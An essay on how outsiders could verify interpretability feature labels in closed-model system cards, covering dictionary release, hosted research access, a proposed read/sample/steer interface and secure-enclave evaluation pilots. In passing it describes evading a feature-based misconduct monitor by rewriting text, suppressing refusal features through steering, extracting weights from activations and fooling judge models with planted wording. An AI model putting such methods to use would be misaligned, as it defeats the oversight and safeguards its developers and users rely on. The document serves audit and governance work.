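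Publishing a dictionary's weights doesn't prove that it belongs to the released model. Without the model's activations, outsiders couldn't tell it from a dictionary for an earlier snapshot, or even for a different model with layers of the same width. A developer who only wants to prove that the dictionary existed by a certain date could publish a hash of the file instead, without revealing its contents.

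### What publication would give away

Publishing a dictionary's weights would most obviously reveal the width of the model's internal layer, meaning how many numbers each activation contains. Every feature direction has one entry per number, so a reader can count them. A reader can also calculate the width from the number of features and the ratio of features to width. Llama Scope's smaller dictionaries have 32,768 features, eight times the width, so the width is 4,096. For comparison, Llama Scope lists the number of features in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but can give the ratio only as "Proprietary".

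A leaked width would help a competitor narrow down a model's total size. A standard language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 12 × 32 × 4,096², or about 6.4 billion, not far below the actual 8 billion. But the competitor would still have to guess the number of layers, and the formula fails for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

Outsiders may be able to learn the width anyway. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues showed that ordinary paid queries could reveal the width of some commercial models. For some, they could also recover the last matrix, which turns activations into word scores, up to an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, which shows that they consider this information worth protecting. In 2026, Charnock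 and colleagues warned that output probabilities can reveal internal dimensions, which suggests that the concern remains.

It is harder to say how much a dictionary would help someone rebuild or imitate a model. It contains neither the weights that turn text into activations nor those that turn activations into an answer. Imitators usually train on a model's outputs, and a list of directions doesn't include the text that activates each one. The danger is greater if something else has leaked too. Someone who had stolen the weights could use the dictionary to find features for refusal or for being tested, without having to train one. Someone who had recovered the last matrix might be able to work out which words each feature makes more likely, if they could solve the problem of the unknown coordinates. But a thief with all the weights can remove refusals by further training, without a dictionary.

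Publishing a closed model's full dictionary seems moderately risky and has little benefit, so it isn't worthwhile unless somebody outside the company can also obtain the model's activations.

### Releasing only the cited features

A developer could instead publish the numbers for only the features it cites as evidence. For a layer as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's, one feature consists of 4,096 encoder weights, 4,096 decoder weights, an offset and perhaps a threshold, or about 8,200 numbers. The larger Llama Scope dictionaries contain more than a billion numbers.

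Publishing the weights for only the cited features would tie each label to one exact direction, so the developer couldn't later substitute a better-behaved feature without anyone noticing. An auditor with access to the model's activations could calculate when each feature fires instead of relying on the developer's figures. Readers could compare the cited features with each other but couldn't look for near-duplicates in the rest of the dictionary, so the developer should also publish the closest few hundred features from there.

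Whether an auditor can check a few features without the entire dictionary depends on the type of SAE. In most designs, a feature fires whenever its own calculation passes a threshold, regardless of the other features. A "TopK" SAE keeps only the K strongest features at each token, so an auditor would need the entire dictionary to know whether a feature fires. He and colleagues report that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are of the first type and the GPT-4 dictionaries are TopK. They trained their own SAEs with TopK and then converted them to fixed thresholds. A developer could do the same before releasing part of a TopK dictionary, but it would then have to confirm that the labels still held, since the conversion changes when features fire.

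Publishing even one feature's direction reveals the layer's width. If the developer considers that too sensitive, it can publish a table of cosines between the cited features, which lets readers compare them without seeing their directions. It can also publish a single hash of the whole dictionary, using a Merkle tree as it would for the list of firings, and show the features only to an auditor. For a dictionary of 34 million features, the auditor would need 26 hashes to confirm that a given feature was in the dictionary that was hashed.

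## Hosted research access: remote experiments without copying the model

A feature dictionary is of little use without the model's activations, but outsiders don't need their own copy of the dictionary or the model. The developer can keep both on its servers and let researchers run experiments there, an arrangement that AI governance researchers call structured access.

### Lending the tool without the file

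Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy it, share it and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. If the developer instead keeps the file on a server and lets people use the model remotely, it can limit what they do and withdraw their access at any time. OpenAI's GPT-3 service was an early example that let approved customers use the model without downloading it.

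Shevlane suggests two ways of extending this to interpretability. A researcher could send the developer a program that automates an analysis, and the developer would run it and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could work with the model's internals directly, after agreeing not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. Shevlane doesn't settle how much detail either arrangement could safely allow.

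For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers need. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built, 9 studied openly available models, and 2 used a mixture. None relied only on a developer's interface for outside users.

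Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build "research APIs", which are interfaces with more functions than the commercial ones. These would offer output scores, further training, stable versions, families of related models and clear information about which model is answering. They left out reading or changing a model's internals because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Without that access, outsiders could not use a research API to check a feature label.

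They do note that researchers can sometimes use internal values without seeing them, for example by training a classifier on activations that never leave the server. One of their interviewees thought researchers could map where a model handles information without knowing the numbers involved. Another objected that such work would still reveal how many components the model has and how large they are. That objection is weaker for checking a published label, because the calculation is known in advance and the developer can set it up without telling the checker any sizes.

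### How NDIF runs an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows that remote work on a model's internals is practical. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a free software library, and NDIF runs them on models it keeps loaded.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A few lines of code set three numbers at a point in a middle layer to 10 at the last token, then save the model's output. NNsight converts these lines into a list of operations, called an intervention graph, and sends it to a server instead of running the code on the researcher's computer. The server runs the model up to the chosen point, makes the change, finishes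 the run and returns only the values the researcher asked for. The edit inverts the meaning of the answer, so the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

A researcher could read a feature in the same way. The graph would include the SAE's encoder calculation for that one feature and save only the result, so one number per token would leave the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues already run some calculations on the server, but they do so for speed. In their tests of edits, NDIF was much faster than Petals, an older system that sends activations to the researcher's computer and back for every edit.

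NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models, all of which are open. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or collaborator. Hosting is useful even for open models, because the largest need several machines just to load. Anyone who doubts a result from NDIF can also download the model and repeat the experiment elsewhere, a safeguard that a closed model would lack.

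Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could feasibly offer the same service for closed models, and encourage them to do so. Engineering doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The researchers describe an internal Anthropic system, Garçon, that dates from 2021 or earlier and lets the company's researchers inspect and modify large models remotely. But Garçon runs any code its users write, a risk that is reasonable with employees but not with strangers. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that this kind of gap in access between insiders and outsiders could grow.

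### Writing tests on a mock model

A developer could let outsiders write their own code by inspecting it before it runs. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has designed a system for this called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

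The owner gives the researcher a mock asset for writing and debugging the test. It has the same structure as the real asset but contains invented values. The owner then runs the approved code on the private version. OpenMined's *How-to Guide Series* calls the pair a "twin endpoint". The private model can stay where it is, and OpenMined's *Custom API Endpoints* explains how to connect PySyft to a model on another company's cloud service.

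EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, describes a trial in which an outside evaluator used mock data to write a query for a developer's private training data. The trial did not involve a model's internals, but a similar method could be used to check feature labels, with a small open model and its own feature dictionary serving as the mock data. A checker could write a complete steering experiment on the open model, including the grading code, and would learn nothing about the closed model until the real results came back.

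This is the most flexible form of hosted access, but the developer sees every test before approving it and can refuse inconvenient ones. Reviewing code is also slow, and a reviewer may miss a program that hides extra information in an answer that looks ordinary. A developer could avoid most of these problems by approving a few operations once and letting checkers use them freely.

### An interface for checking labels

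The interface described here illustrates how little access a label check needs, though no developer is known to offer it. Its three operations work only on features that the developer has cited as evidence.

| Operation | The checker sends | The server returns | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Any text | The feature's activation at each token | Recall |
| Sample | A range of strengths and a number of firings | Random firings in that range from a fixed text collection, and how many there are in total | Precision |
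| Steer | A prompt and a strength, positive or negative | Answers with the edit, without it, and with an unrelated edit of the same size | Causal role |

To test the recall of the guilt feature from the Mythos Preview card, a checker might write 200 passages in which someone feels guilty and send them to the "read" operation. If the feature fires on 120, its recall on this set is 60%, give or take 7 points. The checker could also send passages that come close to expressing guilt but don't. "Read" should accept whole agent sessions in the model's own format, including commands and their results, because Anthropic used the label on that kind of text. If Anthropic also released the full session with the emptied files, a checker could see where else in that session the feature fired.

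Passages the checker writes can't measure precision, because they don't show how common each kind of text is in use. The "Sample" operation can measure it by drawing firings from a fixed collection, and the hashed list and lottery described earlier would stop the developer from choosing them. The operation could also cover private sessions that the developer can't publish. The checker would write a grading program using mock sessions, the developer would run it on the real firings, and the server would return only the share of firings that the program marked as fitting the label.

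The grading program will make mistakes, but the checker can measure them on public text and correct for them. Suppose it accepts a share s of the firings that truly fit and a share t of those that don't. If it accepts a share q of the private firings, the label's precision p follows from

q = s·p + t·(1 − p), so p = (q − t)/(s − t)

With s = 0.95, t = 0.10 and q = 0.78, precision is 0.68/0.85, or 80%. This correction is reliable only if the program makes the same kinds of mistakes on private sessions as on public text.

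"Steer" has to allow several strengths in both directions, because strengthening and suppressing the "unsafe and risky code" feature both reduced the search for credentials. It also needs many runs. If the model takes a destructive action in 30% of 200 control runs and 20% of 200 steered runs, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8. Steering is the most dangerous operation to offer, since a checker who suppressed a feature involved in refusals might get the model to help with a weapon. For such features, the developer could fix the prompts or return a grade for each answer instead of the text.

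Every reply would identify the model version and the exact feature, and include the dictionary's hash. Ideally, the server would hold both the snapshot that the label came from and the released model, so checkers could send the same text to each. Checkers would still need the developer's records to learn how it chose the feature.

### One number or the whole vector

The "read" operation reveals more if it returns the whole list of numbers than if it returns one feature's activation. In the toy example from the start, the list was (2.0, 0.3). The "bridges" feature returns 1.5, and someone who knows its encoder row and offset can work out that the first number is 2.0, but learns nothing about the second. The "cooking" feature returns zero, which reveals only that the second number is 0.5 or less.

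The same arithmetic applies to a real layer, such as one in Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. A checker would need readings from 4,096 independent features, all firing on the same token, to solve for the exact activation. Far fewer fire on any one token, but someone who had the dictionary could rebuild most of the activation from those alone. The developer should therefore limit how many features each checker can read. At two bytes per number, one feature's readings over a million tokens would take up 2 megabytes, most of them zeros, while the full activations would take up about 8 gigabytes.

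Full activations reveal the layer's width. They would also let outsiders train their own dictionary, which would be excellent for checking labels but is a large part of what developers want to prevent. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the model's weights without much difficulty. Suppose one step in the model multiplies a 4,096-dimensional input x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. Someone who sees x and y for 4,096 linearly independent inputs can solve for W, and a few thousand words of text would supply enough tokens. Activations from a single layer aren't enough to do this directly, but NNsight gives users the inputs and outputs of every part of the model.

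Because stealing weights this way takes a lot of data, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes limiting how much users can download, so that extracting a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A checker who received a two-byte reading of one feature for each token would have to send a trillion tokens to receive that much data, and those readings still wouldn't determine the weights.

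A single number can also help someone evade a monitor. If the developer uses the guilt feature to monitor the model for misconduct, anyone who can see the feature's readings can rewrite a text until the feature stops firing. Rounding the readings and limiting the number of queries would slow this down. The developer could also restrict the service to features that it cites in published evidence and doesn't use for live monitoring.

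### What outside evaluators get today

Apparently no frontier developer yet offers outsiders this kind of access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement, and a developer may have started one since. But no developer has published terms under which a checker could apply for access to activations or features. NDIF describes the commercial services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black-box only.

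The nearest precedent is the testing of safety classifiers, which act as filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes that test AI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as the classifiers' scores. A classifier score is a number that an internal part of the system assigns to a text, much like a feature's activation. These developers have therefore already accepted sharing internal numbers with trusted government testers, though classifier scores reveal less than feature activations about how the model itself works.

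Charnock and colleagues sort the access that evaluators could receive into three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, saved versions from training, versions without refusal training, written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests; at least 20 business days |
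| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, output probabilities, filter responses | Detailed test methods and deployment settings; at least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, training with the evaluator's own objective, full access to filters | Full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days |

Reading individual features doesn't fit neatly into these access levels. Charnock and colleagues class observing neuron activations as grey-box access in general, but their grey-box level, AL2, doesn't include it. Only AL3 includes activations, together with everything else inside the model. A service that read one feature would go beyond AL2 but reveal far less than AL3, and a developer that saw only these three options might refuse it as too deep. A separate entry for reading named features would make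 the levels more useful for checking labels.

The European Union's code of practice is the main policy document on this access. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, companies that sign the code must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, the model's specification, training data and earlier test results where the risk and the method call for it. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning.

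On their reading, the code allows signatories to provide activations but doesn't require it. The code is also meant for finding out whether a model is dangerous, and a company could comply without letting anyone test the feature labels in its system card.

Security worries are one reason developers hold back. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a taskforce report by Hurel and colleagues that identifies seven security risks, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The risks are model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. A matrix rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and computing infrastructure. The report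 also proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

This approach favours a narrow interface. "Read" and "sample" carry little risk of theft if they cover a few features, while "steer" mainly raises the risk of bypassing safeguards. Accounts that expire automatically would keep access from lasting too long. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on common terms and access tiers, put secure access into practice through shared standards, and revise the framework as threats change. The field is still some way from that agreement. In *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of an event on the same subject, RUSI says there is still no shared operational definition of access.

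### When the developer runs the server

All seven of the RUSI risks are to the developer or its model. Checkers face another risk, that the developer, which controls the server, could return false readings or run a different model from the one it named.

Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from closed models even when nobody was trying to deceive them. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer hadn't trained the model that way. In another case, researchers wanted to measure the effect of one kind of training by comparing two OpenAI models, but gave up because they couldn't tell whether both started from the same base model.

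A checker can catch careless substitutions. The server's ordinary answers should resemble the commercial product's, and output probabilities should match closely if both services provide them. These models process text from left to right, so a feature's activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. If the checker sends the same opening with two different endings, the readings for the opening should therefore agree, apart from small rounding differences. When the checker uses "read" on a text from the hashed list that the developer committed to, the feature should also fire at the listed strength.

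A determined developer could pass all of these tests without using the real feature. It could run the real model for the answers and take the "readings" from a separate classifier trained to recognise text about guilt. The classifier would be consistent, and because the developer built it to match the label, it would probably have better precision and recall than the real feature. The developer could make the hashed list with the same classifier. To fake "steer", it could give the model hidden instructions instead of changing an activation.

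Bau's memo suggests having a neutral host, an organisation with no stake in the result, run closed models for outside researchers. Bau expected the National Science Foundation's service to be neutral in this sense, although so far it hosts only open models. The host could check that the deposited weights reproduce the commercial product's answers and that the dictionary matches its published hash, then calculate the features itself, which would prevent a developer from using a fake classifier. But developers would have to give the host their most valuable file, and checkers would have to trust the host. Attestation could provide some of the same assurance on the developer's own machines.

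Even without these remedies, hosted access would be a large improvement on a page of chosen examples. A developer can mislead readers of a system card just by leaving things out, even unintentionally, whereas misleading users of a hosted service would require employees to build a false system, keep it consistent and stay silent about it. The deception would also breach a contract if the terms of access included a signed statement that every reading comes from the named model and dictionary.

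### Who gets in and what they can publish

A developer that chooses who checks its labels can exclude critics. Shevlane raises the broader objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and require a minimum of access for outside interpretability tests. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board separate from the company's own research could judge each application, and that more trusted researchers could get deeper access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme.

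Screening of users for the three-operation interface could be fairly light. "Read" and "sample" on public text reveal so little that the developer could open them to anyone who registers and accepts a query limit. An independent board would then need to rule only on steering and on tests that use private sessions. Checkers would also not have to reveal a planned test to the company whose claim they doubt.

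Publication terms affect what the public can conclude from the checks. Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who receive sensitive details may have to keep them secret, which could limit what they publish. Secrecy is reasonable for a detail such as a layer's width, but a developer should not be able to block the result of a label check. If the developer could choose which of several teams published, readers might see only the most favorable result, which could be due to chance. A fair agreement would give the developer a fixed period to remove hazardous text or private details, and would require publication of every completed check, including those that count against the label.

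Checkers also need legal protection, because their work can look like misuse. Someone testing a feature labelled "bioweapons" has to send the model text about bioweapons, and an automatic system may suspend the account. Mozilla recommends safe harbour policies, under which a company promises not to punish researchers who work in good faith. It also recommends rules for responsible disclosure and fast appeals for researchers who lose access. The safe harbour promise should also cover criticism, so that a developer can't end a team's access because of an embarrassing result.

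## Secure enclaves: three pilots from 2024 to 2026

With hosted access, the developer runs the server, so it can return false readings and see every test a checker sends. A secure enclave can help with both problems. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the operator cannot read, and it can issue an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. Three pilots have tried enclaves for evaluating language models, but none has let an outsider read the internals of a closed model.

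### How an enclave evaluation works

The manufacturer of an enclave's chip burns secret numbers into it, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

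While it starts up, the enclave hashes each layer of its software, from the operating system to the application. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce)

Here sk is the chip's private key, and the nonce is a random number that the checker has just chosen, which shows that the report is not a replay of an old one. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need to attest too. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the user's computer requests reports from both the main processor and the GPU before it sends any data.

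A hash helps only if the checker knows which software it belongs to. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) therefore want every layer above the chip's own firmware to come from public source code, with a build process that always produces the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software, and one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The enclave also puts a fresh public key in its report, so that only the enclave the report describes can read data encrypted for that key.

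An evaluation between two parties who don't trust each other then goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on what to run, and one of them rents the enclave. The renter can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
3. Each writes its code, using mock assets where it needs them, and submits it.
4. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing that only one of them has approved.
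5. The developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the test material, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Users still have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to collude, which Trask and colleagues say the two would have to do to break the guarantees.

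### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used nothing secret. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

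The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the five-row test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. They found the technical detail difficult and wanted something like the lock icon that shows a website is secure.

The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but a company would not accept it for its best model. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the rehearsal had not reached the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

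### Secret prompts for a closed Gemini model

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that it had reached that goal (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The closed model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts for harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

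The pilot was meant to stop test questions from leaking into training. Trask and colleagues' technical report on the pilot cites a study that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The report describes the set-up but gives no scores.

It also shows that the pilot exposed no internals. The model received prompts and returned answers, so this was black-box access with better secrecy. According to the same report, some evaluators do receive a model's weights for work such as probing activations and steering, but they tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its employees.

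Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary functions that were too hard to replace within the project, so AVERI could not have all of the code inspected. It accepted the set-up knowing this. Outsiders can't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

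Google also owned the cloud. One argument for trusting enclaves is that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, but this is much less reassuring when the cloud company is the developer under test. The pilot was still clearly better for keeping prompts secret than typing them into Google's ordinary service. But in a label check, the developer has a reason to want a particular result, so the checker should insist on another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

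### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, had tried the missing part two months earlier on an open model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the work in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result. Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK institute (now called the AI Security Institute). The library adds "hooks", small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs.

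Running the hooked model inside an enclave took 33.4% longer than running it outside. Without hooks, the enclave added only 6.7%. The hooks take little compute, but they disable a speed optimisation. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and has the GPU replay the recording, which takes a single command. A replay would skip the hooks, so the library turns recording off and the processor sends every instruction separately. This greatly increases the traffic between processor and GPU, all of which the enclave encrypts.

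Timings for another model separate the two effects:

| Set-up | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The percentages leave out the largest slowdown, which comes from turning the recording off, with or without an enclave. The hooked model in an enclave takes nearly five times as long as the fastest set-up (2.168/0.445), and most of the difference comes from this change. That would be a serious problem for a commercial service but not for a label check, which might need a few million tokens. A label check also reads only one layer, and McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that the software could keep the recording for all the others.

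Side by side, the pilots leave an obvious gap:

| Pilot | Model | Test material | Internals read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 (open) | Five public rows | No |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 (open) | Interpretability measurements | Yes |
| Google DeepMind and partners, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | Secret prompts | No |

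No pilot made public so far has given access to a closed model's internals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard interface for reading a model's internals and a controlled exit for results. It judges the enclave technology ready for production, so the remaining work of building and testing the interface seems modest.

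### A label check that keeps both sides' secrets

Suppose Anthropic and an outside checker wanted to test the "guilt and shame" label from the Mythos Preview card in an enclave. They could divide the material like this:

| Material | Supplied by | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and the weights of the guilt feature | Developer | Checker |
| Private agent sessions | Developer | Checker |
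| 200 passages about guilt, 200 near misses, prompts for steering | Checker | Developer |
| A judge model and its instructions | Both, from open models | Nobody |
| The test program | Checker, with the developer's approval | Nobody |

The program would run the model over the sessions, list every firing of the feature, and use public random numbers to draw 200 from the strongest 1% and 200 from the rest. The judge model would classify each sampled firing as fitting the label or not. The program would then count how many guilt passages and how many near misses make the feature fire. Finally, it would replay a situation in which the model can take a destructive action, 200 times at each of four steering strengths (two up and two down), 200 times with an unrelated edit, and 200 times with no edit. The judge model would count the destructive actions.

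Only ten numbers would leave the enclave, each between 0 and 200. Two concern precision, two concern recall and false alarms, and six concern the feature's causal role. The checker would never read a customer's session, and the developer would never see the test passages. A developer that knew the passages could pick a feature that happened to do well on them. Keeping them secret would also let the checker reuse them on the next model.

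An open model makes the best judge, since both parties can examine it beforehand and measure its error rate on public text. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a forum post with a working prototype, uses one. The post also warns that the developer can practise on an identical copy until it finds wording that fools the judge, then plant that wording in the sessions. It suggests choosing at random among several judge models when the test runs, and letting each party add its own secret filter for planted instructions. A simpler precaution would be for the developer to commit to the sessions before anyone chooses the judges.

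The judge will also make mistakes, and the checker can't look at the text to settle a dispute. The post proposes letting developers appeal inside the enclave. A developer who thinks the judge wrongly rejected a firing could submit a second question to resolve the dispute, under instructions that both parties have signed. A public log would record every appeal, including failed ones, so anyone could see if a developer kept appealing until one succeeded.

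Duddu and He built a related system, in which open models with 7 to 9 billion weights answer questions about private documents inside an enclave. An enclave alone was not enough, because the models could still give away private details in their answers. They added training against such leaks and a second model to screen every answer. A judge whose verdicts leave the enclave only as totals has far less opportunity to leak. Their attestations would suit a label check well, because they cover the result as well as the software:

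σ_inf = Sign_sk(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π denotes the instructions, and σ_in and σ_M are signed hashes of the private input and the model's weights. Anyone could then confirm that the ten published numbers came from these sessions, this judge and these instructions.

### What hidden code could still fake

The code that runs a model contains trade secrets, so the developer will want to hide some of it from the evaluator. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each party black out parts of its code, provided a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays, that can't send data anywhere, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code can't leak the prompts.

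That protects the evaluator's secrets, but it doesn't guarantee that the readings are genuine. The fake classifier that could defeat hosted access also consists of additions and multiplications, so the developer could hide it in the blacked-out code. The attestation would still correctly confirm that this code ran.

The checker could make this much harder by splitting the hidden code at the layer where the feature is. The first part would pass its activations to a short open program, which would read or steer the feature and then pass the activations to the second part. In a standard language model, the later layers use only these activations from the earlier ones, so if the first part output made-up numbers, the model's answers would be nonsense. A developer could still add a false signal in the first part and remove it in the second, but it would have to build this into both parts before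 committing to their hashes. A trusted reviewer who read the code in confidence could find it. Nobody seems to have tried this design.

### Whether it is the model that customers use

An attestation can prove that a file with a certain hash produced the ten numbers, but not that customers get their answers from the same file. An enclave provides what *Auditor-in-a-Box* calls a positive commitment, which is proof that something happened, but not a negative commitment, which is proof that nothing else is happening.

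Comparing the enclave's answers with the commercial product's would again expose a completely different model. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider can swap in a cheaper model or a compressed version of the advertised one, and that customers can't detect infrequent swaps from the text alone.

The link would be stronger if the developer also served its customers from enclaves. The audit and the product would then each come with a signed hash of the weights, and anyone could compare the two. Developers have other reasons to want this, such as protecting customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes how such a service could work. The post itself suggests that auditors with access to the company's systems should return periodically to confirm that the tested pipeline is still in use.

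As with hosted access, the enclave should hold both the snapshot that the guilt label came from and the released model, and report ten numbers for each. The results still wouldn't show how Anthropic chose the feature. Even if the company repeated its search inside an enclave, it could have run the search elsewhere first and brought in only the version it liked.

### Attacks on the hardware

Everything so far assumes that the chip keeps its key secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root attestation key from the first generation of AMD chips with the relevant protection. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist.

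Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), researchers have broken them by tapping the connection between processor and memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000, and both Intel and AMD say their products don't defend against this. An attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, so a dishonest operator could keep it on its own premises and attack it there. The paper proposes combining the chip's report with one signed by the cloud provider, which shows that the machine is in that provider's data centre. This works well as long as the cloud belongs to a neutral company, since it gives no protection against a developer that owns the cloud.

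The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing (the industry's name for this technology) is not sufficient on its own to secure a whole system. That is a reason to combine enclaves with contracts and inspections when checking labels. Enclaves are still worth using, because the realistic alternative is to accept the developer's claims without evidence. A company that physically attacked a chip to make a feature label pass the check would also take a large legal risk for a small gain.

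### Leaks through timing and small results

An observer who can't read an enclave's memory can still learn something about the private text from the running time, because a language model takes longer to write a longer answer. Duddu and He prevent this by having the model always produce the same number of tokens and discarding the padding afterwards. The paper on the 2024 rehearsal predicts a similar problem in large clusters, where the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model is built.

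The results can also leak data. Ten whole numbers between 0 and 200 carry at most 10 × log₂ 201, or about 77 bits, so stealing the 16 trillion bits of a trillion-weight model through them would take about 200 billion label checks. The sessions are more exposed than the weights, because a random ten-character password has only about 66 bits and a malicious test program could fit one into the results of a single run. The developer therefore has to read the program even if its output is small.

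Even a program that works as described can leak customer data if a checker runs it often enough. If the checker runs the same count with and without one customer's session, the difference shows how the judge classified that session. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one session in a million. To reduce this risk, the developer can fix the collection of sessions in advance, refuse to report on small groups and limit the number of runs. The prototype behind *Auditor-in-a-Box* applies rules of this type, and *Auditor-in-a-Box* also suggests limiting some audits to one bit a week. A label check would have to release more than that, but only once per label and model version.

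### Chips that have no enclave

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. More recently, Song wrote that attestation still doesn't extend to TPUs or to Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium alongside NVIDIA chips, but it describes a way to use accelerators that lack native support for confidential computing, by connecting them to an enclave on an ordinary processor.

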